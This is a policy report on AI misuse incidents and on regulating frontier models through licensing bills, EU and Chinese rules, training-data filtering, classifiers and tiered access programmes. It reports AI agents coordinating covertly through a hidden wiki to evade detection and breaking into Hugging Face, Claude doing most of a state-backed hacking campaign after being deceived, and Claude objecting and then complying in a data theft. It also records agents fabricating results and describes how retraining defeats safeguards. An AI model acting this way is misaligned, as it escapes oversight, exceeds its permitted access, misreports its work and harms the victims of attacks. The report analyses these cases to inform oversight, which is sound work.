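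Nobody has explained how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that OpenAI was training the model at the time, and that training may have stored the wiki's location in the model's weights, so later copies could go straight there. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it happened, it would be a small, unintended real-world example of copies of a model merging what they learn.

The episode also weakens the objection that agents misbehave like this only when told to hack, since these agents were looking up facts such as construction wages. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes further sites that independent researchers found within days. Clark expects agents to create their own channels more often as they become more capable, and worries that groups formed this way may develop their own goals. The known cases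 show agents adopting one another's plans for passing a test, but not groups developing their own goals.

### Two bombings in 2025

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, guns and where he could legally buy what he needed. The sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device.

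OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the soldier information already public on the internet and had warned him against illegal acts. The police established that he asked the questions, but nobody has shown that the answers made a difference. As a member of the Special Forces, he had better weapons training than most people who might ask such questions, and he could have used a search engine.

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI said that records from an AI chat program showed he had researched how to make powerful explosions. It did not name the program or publish its answers, so outsiders can't judge how much those answers helped. Bombers had used the same type of explosive for decades. Prosecutors accused another man of supplying the main ingredient and experimenting with Bartkus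 in his garage. A partner who could watch what went wrong could have helped him as much as a chatbot. The other man died in custody before trial, so no court tested this evidence.

In both cases the marginal risk looks small. A chatbot may have saved each man a few hours of reading in a plan that took weeks or months, and neither had to invent anything. It may have done more, such as correcting a mistake that would have stopped either man, but the public evidence does not show this.

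Such cases will become more common even if chatbots don't help attackers. If half of all adults use chatbots and attackers use them at the same rate, police will find a chatbot history on about half of attackers' devices. To show that chatbots help, investigators would have to compare attackers who used one with similar people who didn't, but there are too few attackers for that.

### Hackers who gave the work to a model

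Hacking provides stronger evidence, because a model can do much of the work itself. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. The group had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

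Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If the operators' own time fell in the same proportion, they could run five to ten times as many campaigns. Most of the software they used was ordinary and freely available, so the model mainly supplied labour and speed, which the operators could also have got by hiring more hackers. Some of Claude's results were fabricated or overstated, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so people still had to check them.

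Almost everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. Some security researchers complained that its report left out the technical traces defenders usually publish so others can check a claim and look for the same intruders.

In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries over about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, which criminals had exploited for years, and usually moved on when a target was properly protected. Amazon concluded that AI had let the attacker work on a scale that would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team.

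The same month, the Israeli security company Gambit Security reported that an unknown hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, beginning in December 2025. According to Gambit, Claude objected at first but then complied, finding weaknesses and writing programs to exploit them. A competent hacker could have done the same without Claude, but more slowly. Anthropic said it had investigated and banned the accounts. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in, so the extent of the theft is less certain than Claude's involvement.

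These cases fit the argument that assembled knowledge is most dangerous where there are few other obstacles. A bomber still has to find materials and handle them without killing himself, whereas a hacker who lets a model do the work needs little more than an account and a target. The cases also suggest that marginal risk is not only a question of information, because models helped all of the hackers get more done, even though none is known to have learned a secret from one.

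### Which cases come to light

A developer can read its users' conversations and its agents' records, but outsiders usually can't, so most cases become known only if a developer looks for them and decides to publish. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The public learned from the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account over violent content eight months before the attack but had not told the police.

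Developers have reasons to publish some cases and not others. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 embarrassed the company, but it also advertised how capable Claude is and how well Anthropic watches for misuse. OpenAI deserves credit for letting METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

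According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki for weeks before the researchers revealed it, and some people inside the company resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged one. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites. Outsiders could find it there, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers keep discovering more such sites. But volunteers can't search a company's internal systems, where agents may have left as many messages or none. Fortune (2026) reports that the revelations led one New York legislator to ask whether AI companies need mandatory rules.

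Finding the cause of an incident requires even more access than finding the incident. METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months, so six days at OpenAI was not enough time to do it.

Counting published cases doesn't solve the problem, because some appear more than once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. It has at least three entries on the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the episode to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German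 Wiki* (2026) attributes the attack on Hugging Face to the same agents, although both OpenAI and the researchers say different agents carried it out. Counting these entries would give three incidents instead of one, two of them in years when no such agents existed.

Careless criminals are probably over-represented too. Amazon learned so much about the firewall attacker because he had left his plans and programs on a server anyone could access. A more careful attacker who ran an open-weight model on his own computer would leave no conversations for the model's developer to find, and his victims might never learn that he had used AI.

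## Licensing of developers and models

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress proposed new laws for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Some would introduce licensing, under which a company would need official permission to train, release or operate a model.

Governments can also control businesses without licensing them. A restaurant owner may have to register her address and let an inspector into the kitchen, and the council can close her down if the inspector finds rats. She doesn't need permission to open, but she needs a licence to serve wine. If AI companies had to register, officials would know who is building large models. Auditors would check how a company manages the models' risks, and a power to block would let officials stop a model they considered dangerous.

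A licence differs from a power to block mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. A company that needs a licence has to wait, but it can release its model if officials only have a power to block. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that combines the two. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before release. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but it could release it without doing so if the government missed the deadline.

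### Permission to train, to release or to operate

If companies needed permission to train a large model, officials could stop a dangerous one from being built. But they would have nothing to test yet, so they would have to judge by the model's planned size, the company's security and the results of earlier models.

Officials can test a model when a company asks to release it, but by then the company may have used it internally for months. Most of the agents that exchanged messages during the July attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a licence for release alone would not have covered them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced just after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but it has a similar gap. It covers only systems that companies offer to others,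 and only incidents outside structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), whereas the July attack began inside a test.

A developer's licence depends on the company, including its owners, security and record. Licensing developers is the most direct response to the fear that those who hold the best systems will abuse them, but it does little to show whether a particular model is safe.

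Licensing became a prominent proposal in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with licences as one possible way to enforce the standards. Some of them worked for leading AI companies, and they acknowledged the danger that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. An early bill of this kind, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced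 AI systems going to market* (2025).

### What the American government does now

No American law requires a licence to release a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. According to MeriTalk, the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

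The government has nevertheless influenced who gets new models and when. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Altman called "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, describes this as government approval in practice and doubts that OpenAI's consent was entirely voluntary.

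Companies do not know what standard they have to meet. House members of both parties asked the Commerce Department what criteria and evidence it had applied in June, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff of California, also asked the administration what public process it uses when deciding to restrict a model's release, export or customers (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

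In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. An auditor can warn a company about a model, but the company still decides whether to release it.

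Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer, say that a licensing bill from Schiff would in effect formalise the administration's approach. This is true in that officials already examine some models before release. But companies can refuse an informal request without breaking the law, unless the government turns to an existing power such as export controls, and those that agree can't show that they have met any published standard. A statute could make refusal illegal and set a published standard for companies to meet.

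### The proposals in Congress

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026:

| Proposal | What would need permission | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | No general licence, but models would have to meet government standards | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | The Commerce Secretary |
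| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing advanced models, until safety rules exist | A new federal department |
| National AI Charter Act | Operating an AI company and releasing high-risk systems | Congress or a new charter authority |
| Anthropic's draft | No general licence | A court |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Independent verification organisations would evaluate models, and a company could not release an advanced model without approval.

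The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, internal or external. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and require people to oversee AI systems that do AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three main bills but criticise its timetable, because most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months. By then, if open-weight models stay only several months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model better than today's best.

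The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies more on disclosure and audit. Developers would publish a report on each frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that large developers would need a certificate that they comply with a framework they choose. Only very large developers would have a licensed verifier judge whether their safety practices are good enough. The bill would therefore license auditors, and companies could release models unless the Secretary suspended one.

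*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July version would also create a public register of the larger developers and require them to report some events that harm nobody, such as losing control of a model. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Her version would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico account that her version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still has no binding federal safety standards. In an earlier letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had called such standards the minimum it expected.

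Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their bill, H.R. 10538, would also suspend advanced AI development until a new department had set safety requirements. Companies that broke the law could be broken up, and their executives could face decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

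Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan is a framework rather than a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), it borrows from the supervision of national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, a smaller one would apply to a new authority, and both would have to renew their charters every ten years. Executives would certify their company's safety each quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own model would need a charter.

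Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline would require risk assessments before training and independent tests before release. It suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, and the government could block unsafe models. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, a court could halt a model. A judge is more independent of the president than a cabinet secretary is, so an administration would find it harder to punish a company it disliked. But the judge would have to weigh evidence on which specialists disagree, possibly within days.

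When this Congress ends in January, any bills that have not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, so a strict licensing law would need either his consent or many Republican votes.

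### Rules in Europe and China, and a withdrawn American rule

The European Union regulates general-purpose models without licensing them. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

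China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to file generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public, if the services could influence public opinion. Although this is called "filing" in the rules, officials examine the service and can refuse to accept it. Under a technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of permitted ones. By the end of March 2025, the authorities had accepted 346 services.

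China has shown that a government can approve hundreds of AI products before launch. But the tests concentrate on what a model may say, including on politics, which testers can check quickly with a list of questions. It is much harder to establish whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The rules also cover services offered to the Chinese public, while Chinese companies continue to publish model weights that anyone abroad can download.

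In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models if training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because a licence could not keep those models' abilities from anyone. Foreign customers could still have used the controlled models through the developer's own service. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

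### One model under three laws

Suppose Congress has passed the bills, and a company called Tarn, based in Ohio, trains a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Its 100,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second, or $4 \times 10^{19}$ in total. The training run passes the EU's threshold after about three days and finishes after 87. Tests then suggest that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software.

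Under the MONITOR Act, an independent verification organisation would evaluate the finished model, and the new regulator would decide whether Tarn could release it. Because Tarn would need approval only for release, it might run thousands of copies on its own work while it waited, unless the regulator used its power to block dangerous models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Tarn would decide for itself. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), training above $10^{26}$ operations makes it a frontier developer in the July version, so it would have to publish a report on the model. If Tarn were a very large developer, a licensed verifier would also judge its safety practices. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines protection as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily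 disagree about that, as forecasters did about the chance of a deadly outbreak.

The Commerce Secretary could stop the model, including its internal use, at any time, but only after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A model's ability to find flaws in hospital software might not meet that test until someone was about to attack a hospital.

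Under EU law, Tarn would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass the threshold. If Tarn planned the whole run in advance, the Commission would learn of the model around the start of training, about three months before it was finished. Tarn would carry out the required tests and decide when to release the model in Europe. The Commission could then examine the model and order Tarn to withdraw it. If Tarn earned €2 billion a year, the maximum fine would be €60 million.

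### Established companies and newcomers

Since Altman's testimony, many people have suspected that large companies want licensing because it would keep out small ones. If approval costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and delay, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $20 million one.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It would cover a company that offers such a system to others only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Companies of that size can afford a review. But a start-up that grows past the limit would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

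Banking provides some evidence on how much licensing keeps newcomers out. More than 100 new banks opened in the United States in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, and almost none in the years after it. Many bankers blamed tighter regulation. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2014 that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three quarters of the fall even without tighter regulation. Their result suggests that regulation may be a smaller barrier than companies claim. But banks needed licences both before and after the crisis, so the result doesn't show how many more would open if licences weren't required.

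Favouritism may be the greater danger. Under Jayapal's plan, every large AI company's survival would depend on a vote in Congress, giving it a strong reason to donate to members' campaigns. A president who controlled licences could reward companies that helped him, and if he left only two or three in business, they would gain the power over everyone else that critics of concentration fear. The current practice also allows favouritism, because the administration can ask for a delay without publishing its standards. A law with published standards, firm deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce the danger.

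### Thresholds, expertise and reach

Many rules use computing thresholds, such as $10^{26}$ operations, because officials can check how much computing went into a model more easily than how dangerous it is. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take about $10^{25}$ in two years and fall below the threshold. Developers can also use distillation to give a small model some of a large one's abilities. Regulators therefore need the power to change the threshold and to cover dangerous models below it, as the European Commission can.

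Definitions based on ability can instead cover too many models. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria for superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill include being able to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already entered secured systems this way. If one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models that companies have today. If a model had to meet every criterion, a developer might avoid the ban by making sure its model failed one.

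Officials may also lack the skill to judge a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Governments can hire skilled people, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, or use private verifiers. Gottheimer objects that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. A verifier that depends on AI companies for its income may also hesitate to fail them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent.

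Even good staff would need a test that predicts harm. Written tests are quick, but they did not predict well what novices could do in the 2025 laboratory trial. A trial like that takes too long to repeat for each model within 60 days. In that time, officials could check whether the weights were secure against theft, whether the safeguards withstood attack and whether agents stayed within their limits. A licence based on these checks would make a company take known precautions, but would not certify that its model was harmless.

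A national licence also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, or stop a developer in another country. An American regulator could keep a Chinese model out of American shops and offices, but a criminal with a copy could still use it. Licensing new models comes too late to control abilities that open-weight models already have.

Licensing can still give defenders more time to prepare for new abilities, partly because rivals can't easily train on the answers of a model that is not on sale. Defenders gain less time if foreign developers catch up on their own. Licensing is most valuable before a company publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous new ability, because no one can prevent its spread afterward.

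### Evidence from medicines, reactors and banks

Drug companies have to prove that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. About four in ten drugs that enter the last stage of human trials never reach an application for approval, even though their makers have already spent years on them. Independent evidence before release can therefore correct a developer's optimism, but requiring it can also reduce the number of new products. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 American law requiring proof that drugs work had more than halved the number of new ones. Later researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused, because fewer new drugs had appeared in other countries too.

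The argument for putting the burden of proof on drug developers also applies to AI developers, but AI can't be tested as reliably as drugs. In a drug trial, researchers can observe the drug's effects directly in the people who take it, and the drug's composition stays the same afterwards. A dangerous use of AI depends on a malicious person, whom researchers can't put in a trial. And a company that updates its model every few hours would soon be selling a version that officials had never examined.

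Nuclear regulators face a closer version of the problem, since they can't test a reactor by letting it melt down. They calculate the risk partly from the measured failure rates of pumps and valves. No comparable failure rates exist for an AI model's conduct. A licence also isn't enough by itself. The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had held its operating licence for little more than a year when part of its core melted in 1979. American regulators now keep inspectors permanently at every operating plant. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have a similar role inside AI companies, where they could see how models behave between formal tests.

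Supervisors already monitor banks continuously, but they don't always act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings outstanding. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors did not fully understand the bank's weaknesses as it grew and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and stricter rules for larger banks applied to it only after long transition periods. An AI regulator's rules would lag in the same way if companies kept releasing better models during the 18 months before the rules took effect.

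## Control of who may use which knowledge

A licence determines whether a company may build or release a model, while access control limits who may use the model or which of its abilities each user gets. Similarly, a library may lend novels to anyone with a card but let only scholars use its medieval manuscripts.

Much of today's practice follows an idea that Toby Shevlane described in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, a company lets people use a model over the internet without giving them a copy of it. The company limits who uses the model and for what, and it keeps the weights to itself so that users can't remove the limits.

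Shevlane considers releasing only part of the file a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to write text, because its replies were often offensive. The release was useful only to people who found a substitute for that code online, and they got the whole chatbot. No intermediate amount of information would have allowed only the harmless uses.

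A developer can limit access to knowledge when choosing the training text, deciding who gets the weights, setting what a hosted model will do, or checking individual users.

### Leaving subjects out of the training text

Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, but if the model never learned a subject, they have to teach it, which should be harder. Filtering the training text is therefore the limit most likely to keep working after developers release the weights.

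O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion weights. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on potentially dangerous biology. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a small language model checked those from the last phase of training and restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

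The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense that left out biology. To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a published set of multiple-choice questions, after removing those a model could guess. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set. When the filtered models had to rate each answer separately, they did no better than chance.

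The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 steps on about 300 million fragments of text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't teach them the missing biology either, though it quickly undid a rival method that suppresses knowledge after training.

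O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $140 at $4 per chip per hour. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing power, because the question set and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. How much text an attacker would need is unknown.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing text. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. An agent with a search tool can find such text itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person can too, and then needs the model less. Filtering therefore protects best when the knowledge is hard to find. Combining it with the rival method stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no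 combination worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

A company that hosts its model could take advantage of this weakness by training the model without the dangerous material, putting that material in a database, and connecting the model to the database only for users the company trusts.

These were small models, trained on about a twenty-seventh as much text as Llama 3. Larger ones may reconstruct part of what a filter removes, since GPT-3.5 could identify Paris from statements that never named it. Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Recipes and laboratory methods appear in particular documents, which a developer can filter out. But Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of its Claude Mythos Preview model to general strength in programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove and still have a useful model to sell.

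### Grading biological data

Specialised biological models learn from genetic sequences, protein structures and experimental results as well as from prose, and keyword filters are little use on genetic sequences. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes grading access to such data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), focuses on pathogens. The scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels, whose name echoes laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open, and the tightest controls would apply to the data most likely to teach a model something dangerous.

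Jassi Pannu, who worked on both papers, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have the data but that nobody should post them "anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it". According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky, so some guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. Leaving the data out achieves little if they stay on the web, because someone else can retrain the finished model on them. Grading will therefore work best for data that laboratories haven't yet published.

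NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to the finished tools. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants developers to rate each tool's risk, verify who is asking for access, and open the riskier tools only to users with a legitimate purpose. It also wants developers to publish their criteria and apply them consistently, partly so that responsible users outside the best-known institutions aren't shut out.

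Both proposals could slow the response to an emergency. Researchers began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines what would have happened under graded access. A workable scheme would need somebody with the authority to open the data within hours. The benefit is also unproven. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that such controls could meaningfully delay dangerous abilities, but says that nobody is doing the experiments to confirm it.

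### Who holds the weights

A developer could also send a model's weights only to selected people, or encrypt them so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane thinks these methods will be hard to make work. A recipient can also pass the file on to others.

A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a hosted model, it allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could change the rules later and cut off anyone who broke them. Withdrawing a model can also deprive honest users of access. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, then suspended all access to both and later restored it.

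Limits on users of a hosted model work only as long as nobody steals the weights. A thief can run the model on their own computers, where those limits don't apply.

### What a hosted model will do

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed with a focus on security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic reasoned that attackers would soon have similar models and that defenders needed to start first.

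Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed on 9 June, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and if they detect hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the restrictions on hacking. It also planned to give some biologists a version without the restrictions on biology and chemistry, but with those on hacking.

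In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. People do try to evade such safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to stop every attempt.

OpenAI made a similar division in September 2026. It classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability and said it would give only a small group of testers access to the full ability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

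A classifier leaves the whole ability in the model and only blocks the way to it. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose switching off part of the model for a single request. They borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a hotel gives a cleaner the keys to the bedrooms but not to the safe. Their method replaces each large table of weights with a sum of simpler ones:

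$$W(g) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_gA_g$$

$W(g)$ is the table that the model uses at privilege level $g$. Each term $B_iA_i$ is a simple table made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. If the full model has 100 terms and a request gets level 60, the model answers with only the first 60 and can't do any computation that needs the other 40. The stored weights don't change, so the next user can have all 100. One part of the system checks the request or the user's role for signs of risk, and a second part sets the level accordingly.

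Rauba and colleagues report that they could suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others. This is attractive because a prompt can't make use of a computation that isn't running, however cleverly it is worded. However, the system still has to choose the right level for each request. Making a medicine and making a poison draw on much of the same chemistry, so a setting that removes one ability may damage the other. Anybody who had the weights could choose the highest level, so the method doesn't work for open-weight models.

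Companies can get part of the same effect by designing a narrow product. Anthropic uses Mythos in a tool that scans a customer's code. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, the tool shows the customer only the flaw or a suggested repair. It rejects requests to carry out an attack.

### Which users get more

A bank's security team and a thief could use the same words to ask an AI system to test whether a flaw in the bank's software lets an intruder in. A classifier that is given only the text of the request can't tell them apart, so companies have begun to check the person as well as the request.

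Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
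| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID and may have to take a live picture of themselves. Organisations give their registration details. A firm that wants Red Team access can present a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found. A small firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply evidence of recent work. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data.

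Anthropic decides who gets access, and it reviews every applicant for the Specialized level together with the US government. A rejected organisation can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The programme provides no appeal to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. In choosing them, OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic runs a comparable programme for life scientists with the US government.

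### How much time a restriction buys

These limits apply only to the company's own model, so they matter less once a comparable open-weight model exists. If a company restricts an ability for $r$ months, open-weight models normally match it after $L$ months, and some rule or agreement delays their release by another $d$ months, the ability stays out of general reach for:

$$T = \min(r,\ L + d)$$

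Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months in general ability and by up to seven in hacking. With those figures, the formula gives:

| The company restricts the ability for | Open models follow after 4 months | Open models follow after 7 months | After 4 months, plus a 6-month delay on open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 | 6 |
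| 12 months | 4 | 7 | 10 |

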